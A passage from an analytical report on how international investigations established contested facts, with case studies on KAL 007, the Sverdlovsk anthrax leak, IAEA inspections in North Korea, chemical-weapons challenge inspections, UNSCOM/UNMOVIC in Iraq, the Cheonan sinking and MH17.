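| Soviet: it flew without navigation lights | On the Soviet tapes, an officer tells Kornukov that the lights are on |
| Soviet: it ignored radio calls | ICAO found that the Soviet side had not called it on any civilian frequency |
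| Soviet: fighters gave clear warnings | The pilot fired his cannon and flashed his lights, but ICAO could not tell how close he was, and the crew never knew he was there |
| American: the Soviets knew it was a civilian airliner | The command took it for an RC-135, although some officers had doubts |

The American claim was wrong about what the commanders knew, but the recordings did not clear them of recklessness. ICAO also could not determine whether the airliner was inside Soviet airspace when the missiles struck, which matters to the legal argument.

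### Facts that four governments could accept

Even this report did not get the Council's endorsement. A British diplomatic telegram to London, UKREP ICAO's *Fact Finding Investigation into Shooting Down of Korean Airlines Boeing 747* (1993), describes how the Council separated the report's facts and analysis from its conclusions. Russia, South Korea, Japan and the United States were prepared to accept the facts and analysis, but Russia and South Korea each disputed parts of the conclusions, for different reasons. Britain proposed releasing the whole report without endorsement, so that nobody had to settle those disputes, and the Council agreed.

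Careful wording in the Dogger Bank report also let governments accept an unwelcome finding. Acceptance was easier for Russia in 1993, however, because Yeltsin could blame the Soviet leadership and take credit for opening the files. All four states' agreement on the technical facts is stronger evidence, because their experts had been in the laboratory and South Korea had to accept that its national airline's crew had made the fatal mistake.

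States made flying safer before they had the full explanation. ICAO published a manual on intercepting civil aircraft in 1984, and changes to its interception rules took effect in 1986. States could agree on both while still disputing whether flight 007 had been on a spying mission.

### The anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow, began dying of anthrax, a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock. American agencies concluded that spores had escaped by accident from a military microbiology site in the city and that the victims had inhaled them. US officials said the site was mass-producing the bacterium, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Producing it for weapons would have violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Soviet officials blamed the outbreak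 on contaminated meat.

The Soviet explanation seemed believable because anthrax was common among animals in the region and had broken out among livestock south of the city that spring. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented it to American scientists and officials. They described 96 human cases, of which 79 were gastrointestinal and 17 affected the skin. All 64 deaths were in the gastrointestinal group.

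Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had spent years asking for access, attended those meetings with three of his later co-authors. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that the four thought the visiting physicians had made "a plausible case" but wanted more evidence from autopsies and from the pattern of cases. They were right to ask for it, because although the physicians' figures were precise, outsiders could not check them.

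Meselson and colleagues finally reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital and public health records. The team rebuilt the list of cases from other sources, including interviews with families, gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. Russian pathologists who did autopsies in 1979 had by then published evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores.

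The interviewers asked where each patient had been in the first days of April. The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients, and mapped where each had probably been during the day. Sixty of these locations lay in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military site, Compound 19, to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

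The team got a date from five patients who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended military reserve classes at a base inside it. The classes began on Monday 2 April. Airport weather records showed the wind blowing along the strip from four in the morning until seven in the evening that day. In the rest of April, fewer than 2 per cent of the reports showed wind from that direction. The first human and animal cases appeared two to three days after 2 April.

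Cases among people and sheep lined up with one day's wind, which bad meat could hardly explain, though it could explain sick people in the same neighbourhood. The team also calculated how a cloud of spores would spread in that day's weather and got a similarly long, narrow shape. The release could have weighed from a few milligrams to nearly a gram, depending on how infectious the spores were.

A Russian official objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close by. Meselson and colleagues replied that a cloud widens as it thins, so it reaches more people at lower doses. Their reply is slightly weaker because they had not interviewed anyone in Compound 19. They also could not explain why no patient was younger than 24, but neither gap does much to support the theory that contaminated meat caused the outbreak.

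### Testing what Russia disclosed

Investigators got access in both cases because the Soviet system was collapsing. Yeltsin had been the regional Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak. He gave no details, and a few months later the head of his committee on biological disarmament doubted this. Outsiders with only these statements would have had to choose which of the two officials to believe.

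The field team did rely on one important document from the state, a list of 68 dead that officials had compiled from KGB records to compensate families. The list could have left out people whose deaths pointed to the military site. But 61 of the names also appeared on gravestones in the part of the cemetery set aside for anthrax victims, and all but one of the 42 people autopsied were on the list. Russian officials had no control over the wind records, which came from an archive in Colorado, so these served much the same purpose as the Tokyo recording in the airliner case.

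These checks could place the source at Compound 19, but they could not show what the staff were doing there or whether the Soviet Union had broken the convention. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official of the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. Russia had still not let Western inspectors into the site to verify his account when Frontline published it.

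## Weapons inspectors and their rights of access, 1991 to 2003

Meselson's team could work in Sverdlovsk in 1992 because a new government allowed it, whereas a treaty required North Korea to admit the nuclear inspectors who worked there that same summer. North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and had accepted checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that promise.

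The agency had mostly inspected places that governments declared to it. This approach had failed badly in Iraq, where the agency missed a secret weapons programme before the Gulf War of 1991. Time's *Bomb Brigades* links the agency's firmness in North Korea to its wish to avoid a second embarrassment. The agency's agreement with North Korea allowed special inspections of additional places if the state's information was inadequate. The agency had never tried one at an undeclared site.

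### North Korea's plutonium

Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium from the radioactive waste. The plutonium and waste from one batch should match in composition. North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon nuclear centre.

The inspectors sampled both the plutonium and the waste. Hans Blix, the agency's head, told the UN Security Council that the two were like "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and that there was waste the inspectors had not seen. The analysis also suggested several rounds of reprocessing. Laboratories can date reprocessing because it removes americium, an element that one form of plutonium steadily decays into. The amount of americium in a sample therefore shows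 how long ago the plutonium was reprocessed.

The samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The inspectors needed the waste to find out, and waste is much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix said that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

At first the agency relied on an invitation from North Korea, which had told Blix that agency officials could visit any site, declared or not. In September 1992 two officials saw a building under military control that appeared to have one storey. Satellite pictures from a "third party", the United States, later showed that the builders had put in a lower storey and then hidden it with landscaping. Other pictures showed people covering a second site with earth, removing its road and planting trees. Blix asked to go back and take samples,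 but North Korea replied that sampling would not be "normal" on such a visit.

On 9 February 1993 Blix therefore demanded a special inspection of both sites. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reproduces the articles he relied on, which gave the agency a limited right of access. The agency could obtain extra access only "in agreement with" North Korea. If the two disagreed, the agency's board of member governments could declare access "essential and urgent" and call on North Korea to grant it.

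The board did so on 25 February, without a vote, after seeing the satellite pictures in closed session. According to an account on the website of PNNL, a US government laboratory, this was the first time the governors were shown such a presentation about one state. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the board found the country in breach of its agreement and referred the matter to the Security Council. The IAEA recorded that its inspections stopped altogether in September 1993. A 1994 deal between the United States and North Korea froze the reactor and postponed the question of the two sites, which the agency was never able to sample.

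North Korea had objected that the sites were military and that the agency was using another state's information. The agency offered arrangements to protect military secrets and said it was interested only in the space under the building's floor. It answered the second objection by saying that its doubts came from its own samples and North Korea's own statements. This is a good answer because the United States could in principle have doctored a photograph, but it had no way to tamper with material that North Korea had handed over. The inspectors used the pictures only to decide where to look next.

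### Inspection on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which states began signing in January 1993, created a stronger right called a challenge inspection. Under its article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member state can demand an inspection at any location in another member state, and the accused state must permit it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, chooses the inspectors. None may come from the accusing or the accused state, though the accuser may send an observer if the accused agrees.

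The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, can stop an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. This requires 31 votes, three-quarters of the full council, and neither party to the dispute may vote. States consent to these inspections when they join the treaty, whereas the Hague commissions could not begin until the accused state agreed.

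The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the following detailed timetable for a site that the state has never declared.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours after the council receives the request | The council's chance to block the inspection ends |
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors land | The accused state learns which site they want |
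| 12 hours after they land | It must have started recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after they land | If it rejects the boundary that the accuser drew, it must propose another that encloses it |
| 36 hours after they land | It must have brought the inspectors to the boundary |
| 108 hours after they land | It must let them inside |
| 84 hours of inspection | The inspectors leave, unless the state agrees to more time |

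A government that uses all the time allowed can therefore keep the inspectors outside for four and a half days. During that time, the inspectors may take air and soil samples along the boundary and check departing vehicles, but they may not search people or private cars. These rules make it hard to remove a production line or a stock of shells, but they would do little to stop someone leaving with a notebook or a memory stick.

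### How managed access protects secrets

Once inside, the inspectors negotiate with the state over what they may see, a procedure called managed access. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. In exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to a particular room.

The inspected state may also limit what the inspectors learn from a sample. A full analysis of a swab from a chemical plant could reveal a company's recipe for a new drug, so the state can insist that the analysis show only whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present. This works because the treaty lists the chemicals that inspectors are looking for. Investigators of an AI model would mostly lack such a list.

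Another technique is random selective access, in which the inspectors pick a set number or percentage of buildings to enter. If they may enter 5 out of 20 buildings and the state has hidden a laboratory in one, they have a 25 per cent chance of choosing it. If the illegal work takes up four buildings, their chance of entering at least one of the four rises to about 72 per cent. The method is much better at finding a large programme than a small one, and it fails if the state can move things after hearing which buildings the inspectors chose.

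In return, the state must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered or closed has nothing to do with the accusation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The state ultimately decides how much to reveal, but the inspectors must assess in their report how much access they got and whether it was enough to do their job, so any evasion will be on record.

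### Why no state has demanded one

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) states that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. Nor had any member requested the treaty's separate procedure for investigating alleged use. No request for either had been reported by the end of November 2026, even though the United States had for well over a year been accusing Sudan, a fellow member, of using chemical weapons.

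The Sudanese case shows some of the reasons. In its *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026), the United States asked Sudan to declare any production sites and munitions. In July, according to Flatoff's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (2026), it called for "unhindered, transparent access" for the OPCW. Sudan's own committee had found no evidence, and Sudan said Washington had ignored its invitations to send American experts. By November some OPCW members had used a milder procedure and asked Sudan for clarification, which a state must supply within ten days. Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026) reports this from a speech by the OPCW's director-general, who also offered Sudan technical help and asked members to share what they knew.

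The United States had already imposed sanctions based on its own conclusion, so it did not need an inspection to act. An inspection could have weakened its case. The best-documented incidents date from September 2024 and reportedly involved chlorine, which disperses quickly and has ordinary civilian uses. Inspectors who arrived two years later might have found nothing, and Sudan would have cited that as proof of its innocence. An accuser must also set out the information behind its request, which can expose its sources. According to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026), Middle Eastern security officials gave the Washington Post some of the material on Sudan. Experts the newspaper consulted found the material credible but said that proof would require site visits and physical evidence.

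States have also found easier routes than the challenge procedure. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Britain, Ukraine, Malaysia and elsewhere, by invitation or by decision of its governing bodies. Masterson (2021), of the Arms Control Association, urged members to set a precedent by using the challenge procedure. The longer they wait, the more extreme a request will seem, which further discourages any state from making the first one.

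### UNSCOM in Iraq

Iraq had to accept weapons inspectors after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range over 150 kilometres, and kept its oil exports under sanctions until it did. The council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to enforce this, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear work. The inspectors could enter any site without notice, copy documents, take samples and fly over the country.

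Iraq still hid parts of its weapons programme from the inspectors. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries removing large magnets for enriching uranium, while Iraqi guards fired into the air. That September a team found papers on the design of a nuclear weapon and refused to give them up, so Iraqi forces held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days. Inspectors kept their right of access in both cases largely because the United States was ready to use force.

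UNSCOM did some of its best work with trade records. Iraq denied for four years that it had made biological weapons, but UNSCOM learned from suppliers and governments that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraq's hospitals needed only a fraction of that, and the government could not account for some 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin. The following month Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with these agents, and led inspectors to more than half a million pages of documents at a chicken farm.

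UNSCOM relied on governments for nearly everything. They lent it most of its experts and kept paying their salaries. The United States supplied a U-2 spy plane and its pilots, and Israel helped interpret the photographs. From 1996 UNSCOM also intercepted the radio traffic of Iraqi security units to learn how they moved material away from inspectors. These units also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the intercepts could help someone who wanted to kill him.

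In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had benefited from this eavesdropping. In March the Washington Post reported that American agents had also hidden listening equipment in the network that carried pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had used it to spy on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years, often as an excuse for blocking them, and the accusation turned out to be partly true. The inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days, and Iraq never let UNSCOM back.

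### UNMOVIC and what it found

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) and later put Blix in charge. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, who could not take instructions from their governments. A 0.8 per cent share of Iraq's UN-supervised oil revenue paid for them, so no donor could threaten to withdraw funding. Blix still asked governments for intelligence, but one officer handled it, and UNMOVIC gave the governments nothing in exchange.

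Iraq let UNMOVIC inspectors into the country in November 2002, under threat of an American invasion. In less than four months they carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. The US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion, with far more people and no government to obstruct it, and reported in 2004.

| Subject | UNMOVIC and the IAEA, early 2003 | Later American-led findings |
|---|---|---|
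| Nuclear weapons | No evidence that Iraq had revived its programme | The programme ended in 1991 |
| Chemical weapons | A few empty warheads; about 1,000 tonnes of agent unaccounted for | Iraq destroyed its hidden stockpile in 1991; only old munitions remained |
| Anthrax | A "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres survived destruction and might still exist | No stocks |
| Mobile biological laboratories | No evidence of any | None; suspicious trailers almost certainly made hydrogen |
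| Missiles | The Al Samoud 2 could fly too far; UNMOVIC supervised the destruction of about 70 | Iraq had broken the range limit and had plans for longer-range missiles |

The inspectors' direct observations held up well. Their estimates of what might be missing were much less reliable, because they calculated them by subtracting proven destruction from past production. Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and kept poor records, so it could not prove that they were gone. Iraqi biologists later told American investigators that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces and had been too frightened to admit it. Blix warned the Security Council in February 2003 not to assume that unaccounted-for weapons existed, but American and British leaders cited the gaps as grounds for war. American troops later found roughly 5,000 chemical munitions, but these dated from before 1991.

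### Intelligence from governments

The new rules protected UNMOVIC's independence, but they could not make governments share intelligence. In 2004 the CIA acknowledged that it had not shared with the inspectors 21 of the 105 sites it considered most worth inspecting. Most of the tips that UNMOVIC did receive were poor. Blix later said that they led to relevant finds at only three sites, and that none of those finds involved weapons of mass destruction.

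Inspectors can't simply refuse such help. Without satellite pictures, the IAEA would probably not have known where to dig at Yongbyon, and without import records, UNSCOM would have had much less evidence to question Iraq about anthrax. Accepting a photograph or an invoice puts inspectors' standing at far less risk than accepting staff and equipment controlled by an intelligence service. Iraq could dispute what a photograph showed, but it could not claim that inspectors were using the photograph to eavesdrop on its army.

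It also matters whether inspectors receive the evidence itself or only a government's summary. The United States and Britain claimed that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa. In February 2003 the IAEA finally obtained copies of letters that supposedly documented a deal with Niger. Its staff compared the names, dates and letterheads with public information and quickly established that the letters were forgeries.

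## The Cheonan and flight MH17: investigations the accused state rejected

On 26 March 2010 an explosion broke the South Korean warship Cheonan in two near Baengnyeong, a South Korean island close to the North Korean coast, and 46 sailors died. South Korea could raise the wreck from its own waters, but if a North Korean submarine had sunk the ship, much of the proof would be in North Korean naval bases that South Korean investigators could not enter.

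### Who investigated the Cheonan

South Korea's defence ministry, which was also responsible for the navy, set up an investigation within days. The navy would look bad whether it had lost the ship to an accident or to an undetected attack. The Joint Civilian-Military Investigation Group's *Investigation Result on the Sinking of ROKS "Cheonan"* (2010) lists 50 South Koreans, 22 of them military experts, and 24 foreigners from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. Sweden was the only participating country outside Washington's military alliances, and it did not contribute to the finding about who sank the ship, which came from a separate intelligence task force of South Korea and its allies.

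The fullest official account is the *Special investigation of the sinking of the Republic of Korea ship Cheonan* (2010) by the United Nations Command, the American-led force that oversees the southern side of the 1953 armistice. According to the report, the investigators began with 15 possible causes, including grounding, a fuel tank explosion and a collision with a submarine, and ruled out all but a moored mine and a torpedo. On 15 May, trawlers with a special net pulled up a pair of propellers, a motor and a steering section from the seabed near the point of the explosion. The parts matched drawings that North Korea had given foreign buyers of its CHT-02D torpedo. Arms Control Wonk's *The Cheonan Report* (2010) notes that one part also bore a handwritten Korean inscription meaning "No. 1".

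The group announced its conclusion on 20 May, five days after finding the parts and on the first day of campaigning for South Korea's local elections. Its final report in September came to the same conclusion, according to The Korea Times (2010), and put the explosion at a depth of six to nine metres.

A numbered torpedo fragment helped settle the Tubantia case because the German navy itself traced the number to a submarine. North Korea gave the Cheonan investigators no such help, so they relied on intelligence to link the torpedo to a crew. It indicated that a few small submarines and a supply ship had left a North Korean base two or three days before the sinking and returned two or three days after it. The investigators also said that every neighbouring country's submarines had been in or near port.

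The published findings are fairly good evidence that a North Korean torpedo sank the Cheonan, but they contain nothing about who ordered the attack or why. United Nations Command therefore went too far when it called the evidence strong enough to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the attack was "deliberate and premeditated". Officers from Sweden, Switzerland and Poland observed the command's week-long review and endorsed it, but the command kept them out of the intelligence briefing. The Swedish officer received an edited version of the briefing, and the other two received a selection from it. They asked for better access in future.

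### North Korea's offer and the doubts of others

On the morning of the announcement, North Korea's military told Seoul that it would send an "inspection group" to check the evidence. Seoul replied that the matter should go through the bodies set up under the armistice, which the North had boycotted since 1994. The North answered that the sinking concerned only the two Koreas. United Nations Command then recommended a joint observation team under the armistice, so each side was offering a form of inquiry the other had already refused.

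Seoul had some reason to refuse to let Northern officers see the evidence. They could have learned how a South Korean warship breaks up, and they would probably have denounced whatever they saw. But the South had already shown the torpedo parts to the press, so a supervised viewing would have revealed little that was new. It would also have put pressure on the North to explain in detail what it thought was wrong with the evidence.

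Russia sent naval specialists to South Korea for about a week but never published their report. In July the Seoul newspaper Hankyoreh printed what it described as a summary. According to this summary, the Russians thought the ship had touched the seabed, caught a fishing net in a propeller and probably set off a mine. They reportedly also thought the torpedo parts looked as if they had been under water for more than six months, though judging corrosion by eye is unreliable. Without the full report, nobody could check how they had reached these views.

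Scientists raised more specific objections. The investigators had found white powder on the hull and torpedo parts, and said it matched the residue of a test explosion. *Rush to Judgment*, a critique in the Asia-Pacific Journal, found inconsistencies in the results and called for a new team to start again. The critics argued that the powder's X-ray patterns did not match those of the test residue. The investigators replied that explosions leave mostly non-crystalline aluminium oxide, which barely shows up in such patterns. A South Korean geologist later identified the powder as a compound that forms at low temperatures, which supports the critics.

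Critics also asked how the ink of "No. 1" had survived the blast. A heat-transfer engineer calculated that the marked disc would hardly have warmed, which seems a good answer. The powder matters more than the ink because it was meant to link the torpedo parts to the explosion. Without it, that link depends on where the trawlers found the parts and how corroded they were. The broken hull is still evidence of an explosion under the ship.

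PSPD, a South Korean civic group, wanted the authorities to prove that a torpedo had caused the explosion before trying to prove that North Korea had fired it. In a Seoul National University survey that summer, only about three in ten South Koreans said they trusted the findings. In July the UN Security Council condemned "the attack" on the ship without naming an attacker. It noted both the investigators' conclusion that North Korea was responsible and North Korea's denial. China and Russia could accept this wording because it committed them to very little.

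### How Annex 13 separates cause from blame

Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 broke up over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, on its way from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur. All 298 people on board died, about two-thirds of them Dutch. Ukraine was fighting Russian-backed separatists, and the wreckage fell on land the separatists held.

Civil aviation already had rules for such an event. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that founded ICAO, makes the country where an aircraft comes down responsible for finding the cause. The investigators look for ways to prevent future accidents and leave blame and liability to police and courts. People are more likely to admit mistakes to an investigator who is not trying to punish them, and a government under suspicion may find it easier to take part.

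The Dutch Safety Board's *Questions and answers concerning the investigation into flight MH17* sets out who may join an investigation. The countries where the airline is based and where the aircraft was designed and built have a right to take part, and the country leading it may invite others that can supply information or expertise. Each of these countries names an accredited representative to work with the investigation team. Countries that lost citizens have more limited rights. The formal participants get 60 days to comment on the draft report, but the leading country decides the final text.

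Annex 13 also allows the responsible country to hand the investigation to another. Ukraine did so on 23 July, choosing the Netherlands because the flight had left from Amsterdam and many of the dead were Dutch. The Dutch Safety Board, which is independent of the Dutch government, led the investigation. The transfer also meant that Ukraine did not lead an inquiry in which it was a possible suspect, since its army had anti-aircraft missiles too. Ukraine, Malaysia, the United States, Britain, Australia and Russia all had accredited representatives, according to the statement of facts in the European Court of Human Rights' *Ayley and Others v. Russia and 1 other application* (2019). Russia took part because it had supplied information on request.

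Two days before the transfer, Russia had joined every other member of the Security Council in voting for Resolution 2166. The resolution supported an independent international investigation under civil aviation guidelines and recognised Ukraine's efforts to organise one with ICAO. It also demanded that the armed groups not disturb the wreckage and that they let investigators in.

### A crash site the investigators could not reach

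The wreckage covered about 50 square kilometres. Ukrainian and Malaysian investigators, Australian police and journalists visited in the first days and photographed much of it, but the Board judged the area too dangerous for its own staff. Its investigators first got access on 4 November, according to *Ensuring accountability for the downing of flight MH17* (Corlăţean, 2022), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. The investigators began recovering wreckage on 16 November, four months after the crash, and went back the next spring.

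By then, people had moved some pieces, and others visible in the early photographs had disappeared. Local residents handed in parts with no record of where each had fallen. The photographs partly filled this gap in the chain of custody because they showed most of the wreckage before anyone had disturbed it.

Unidentified men had also removed the flight recorders, which the separatists gave to a Malaysian official on 21 July. The Board reported no sign of tampering. Ukraine asked whether experts had verified this, but the Board addressed only Ukraine's other complaint, about what to call the separatists, in its published reply. However, the voice recording fits the physical evidence. It ends with a 2.3-millisecond sound wave that came from outside the aircraft, above the left side of the cockpit.

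### The warhead and the launch area

In October 2015 the Board concluded that a 9N314M warhead had destroyed the aircraft. The warhead was on a missile from a Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft system that can reach more than twice MH17's altitude. More than 800 small objects had pierced the aircraft's skin around the cockpit. Investigators recovered over 500 fragments from the wreckage and from bodies, including the crew's. Some fragments had traces of cockpit glass and aluminium on them, which showed that they had entered from outside.

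Two fragments were shaped like bow ties, and the Board knew of no other warhead in the region with pieces of that shape. Paint on missile parts found on the ground matched paint on foreign objects from the wreckage. This helped link the parts to the aircraft, since anyone could have left them in a war zone. The investigators ruled out aircraft cannon fire because it could not have made so many holes.

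Two Dutch research institutes used the damage to the aircraft to estimate where the missile's warhead had exploded and in what direction it was moving, then calculated where the missile could have been launched. They arrived at an area of about 320 square kilometres in eastern Ukraine. The Dutch Safety Board's *MH17 Crash*, a summary of the report, includes a map with a Russian calculation, which Russia made at the Board's request without accepting that a Buk was involved. When the Russians used the Dutch figures for the explosion, their launch areas fell inside the Dutch one. The dispute was therefore about how to interpret the damage to the cockpit.

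### Objections published with replies

Annex 13 lets participants comment on a draft in private. The Dutch Safety Board published their comments alongside its answers in *Consultation Part A*. Many of the Russian comments drew on work by Almaz-Antey, the Russian company that makes the Buk.

| Objection to the draft | The Board's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Russia: the draft names a warhead model that has no bow-tie fragments | Only the 9N314M has them | Corrected |
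| Russia: nobody matched the steel in the fragments to a warhead | Makers use cheap steel from many batches, so a match is impossible | Rejected |
| Russia: one bow-tie fragment weighed 5.5 grams, but a test suggested at least 7.2 | Fragments chip and wear; Russia ran the test without inviting anyone to observe it | Finding kept, more detail added |
| Russia: a missile from another aircraft could have done it | No known missile of that kind has bow-tie fragments, and a simulated 40 kg warhead did not reproduce the damage | Rejected |
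| Russia: the simulations ignored the manufacturer's data | The Dutch institutes used the new data | New results included |
| Russia: the warhead hit the left engine directly | Some of the damage may have come from it | Amended |
| Russia: add satellite pictures of a Ukrainian Buk battery | Who had which weapons is a matter for the criminal inquiry | Rejected |
| Russia: its video of a radar screen met ICAO's rules on keeping data | ICAO agreed with the Board that the rules cover raw data | Rejected, wording clarified |
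| Ukraine: say that "illegal armed groups" held the launch area | The Board uses politically neutral terms | Rejected |

Readers can see from this that the Board changed its text when Russia was right, that it turned down Ukraine as well, and that some of its answers were weak. Russia argued that the Buk's fuse would have delayed the explosion until the missile was three to five metres further back along the aircraft. The Board replied that the calculated position agreed with information Almaz-Antey had supplied on the detonation device, but it also said in the same reply that it had not received the fuse's logic. It may have had a general description without the detailed design, but it did not explain the apparent contradiction.

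The appendix also records that, at the third progress meeting, Russia's representatives supported the conclusion that a missile had exploded above and to the left of the cockpit and that its fragments had hit the aircraft. They no longer accepted that the missile had been fired from the ground, although the Board said they had accepted this at the first two meetings.

After the Board published its report, Russia's accredited representative, Oleg Storchevoy, sent it what he called new facts under the Annex 13 rule on reopening investigations (*Important facts on the Boeing 777 MH17 crash in Ukraine*, Storchevoy 2016). He wrote that bow-tie fragments lost 3 to 12 per cent of their mass in Russian tests, while the two from MH17 had lost about 30 per cent. He also wrote that the test warhead left many bow-tie holes in an aircraft's skin, while the Boeing had none. He argued that any Buk must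 have come from near the village of Zaroshchenskoye, where Russia had said a Ukrainian battery was stationed.

The strongest of these points is the missing bow-tie holes. A jointly observed test could have examined it, but Russia ran its tests alone. The Board had already answered the argument about Zaroshchenskoye, saying that a missile from there would have caused a different pattern of damage, and it did not reopen the investigation.

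### The criminal inquiry and the vetoed tribunal

Police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium and Ukraine formed a Joint Investigation Team in August 2014 to gather evidence for a trial. Malaysia became a full member that December. The team had access to the Board's information, so the two inquiries differed mostly in purpose. The Board could stop after narrowing the launch location to an area of 320 square kilometres, but the prosecutors had to identify a launch site and the people involved.

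In September 2016 the team reported that the missile had come from a field near Pervomaiskyi, then under separatist control, and that the launcher had come from Russia and later returned. In May 2018 it traced the launcher to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. The Netherlands and Australia then formally held Russia responsible. Russia denied any part in the attack and said it had cooperated fully and had handed over secret technical data, test results and raw radar images.

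Malaysia's membership in the investigation team mattered because it owned the aircraft and had lost 43 citizens, yet had no dispute with Russia and had imposed no sanctions. It was also independent of the other members. When the team named suspects in June 2019, Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, called the charges politically motivated and asked for proof. Malaysia's representative on the team, who had seen the evidence, publicly supported the findings. His support was more credible than an ally's because it contradicted his prime minister.

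Malaysia had also proposed an international tribunal in July 2015, on behalf of all five countries. Eleven members of the Security Council voted for it, and China, Angola and Venezuela abstained. Russia vetoed it, arguing that the proposal was premature and that the inquiry had not given Russia an equal part. A Dutch court had to take the case instead. A 2017 Dutch agreement with Ukraine allowed defendants to appear by video link, according to Внешнеэкономические связи's *Нидерланды одобрили соглашение с Украиной о суде по МН17* (2018).

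Prosecutors charged three Russians and a Ukrainian, none of whom came to court. In November 2022 the judges sentenced two of the Russians and the Ukrainian to life in prison for their part in bringing in and using the missile. They acquitted the third Russian, Oleg Pulatov, the only defendant to send lawyers. Russia refused to extradite the two convicted Russians, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025). The acquittal suggests that the judges did not simply accept the prosecution's case. But the convictions concerned individuals, so other bodies had to decide whether the Russian state was responsible.

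### State responsibility and Russia's appeal

In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for shooting down flight MH17, in a case brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands. The judges did not need to decide whether a Russian soldier or a separatist had fired the missile, because they attributed the acts of both to Russia. They could therefore settle state responsibility even though prosecutors had not yet identified the launcher's crew.

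ICAO's Council had voted on 12 May that Russia had broken the rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight, which states added to the Chicago Convention after the Soviet Union shot down KAL 007. Australia and the Netherlands had brought the case in March 2022. ICAO said this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members. Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia’s ‘deplorable’ MH17 appeal* quotes Russia's complaint of a "pre-arranged decision". That complaint is more plausible than it would be against a court, because the Council is a political body whose 36 members are governments, and Russia had lost its own seat in 2022.

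Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025. It argues that the Chicago Convention does not apply in armed conflict, so the Council had no power to decide. In case the Court rejects that argument, Russia also disputes the Council's standard of proof, its handling of evidence and its attribution of the act to Russia, according to the American Society of International Law. The Court could accept the first argument and decide for Russia without examining the physical evidence from the missile.

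In June 2026 a Russian official said that Russia would soon file its main written argument (РИА Новости, *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17*, 2026). The Netherlands and Australia would then reply, and hearings would follow. On 5 November Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that the case had reached the merits and that the Council's decision was frozen (ПРАЙМ, *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17*, 2026). The Chicago Convention does suspend such decisions during an appeal. Both accounts come from Russia, a party to the case, but nothing suggests that the court had ruled by 5 November.

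### Whether interested parties led the inquiry

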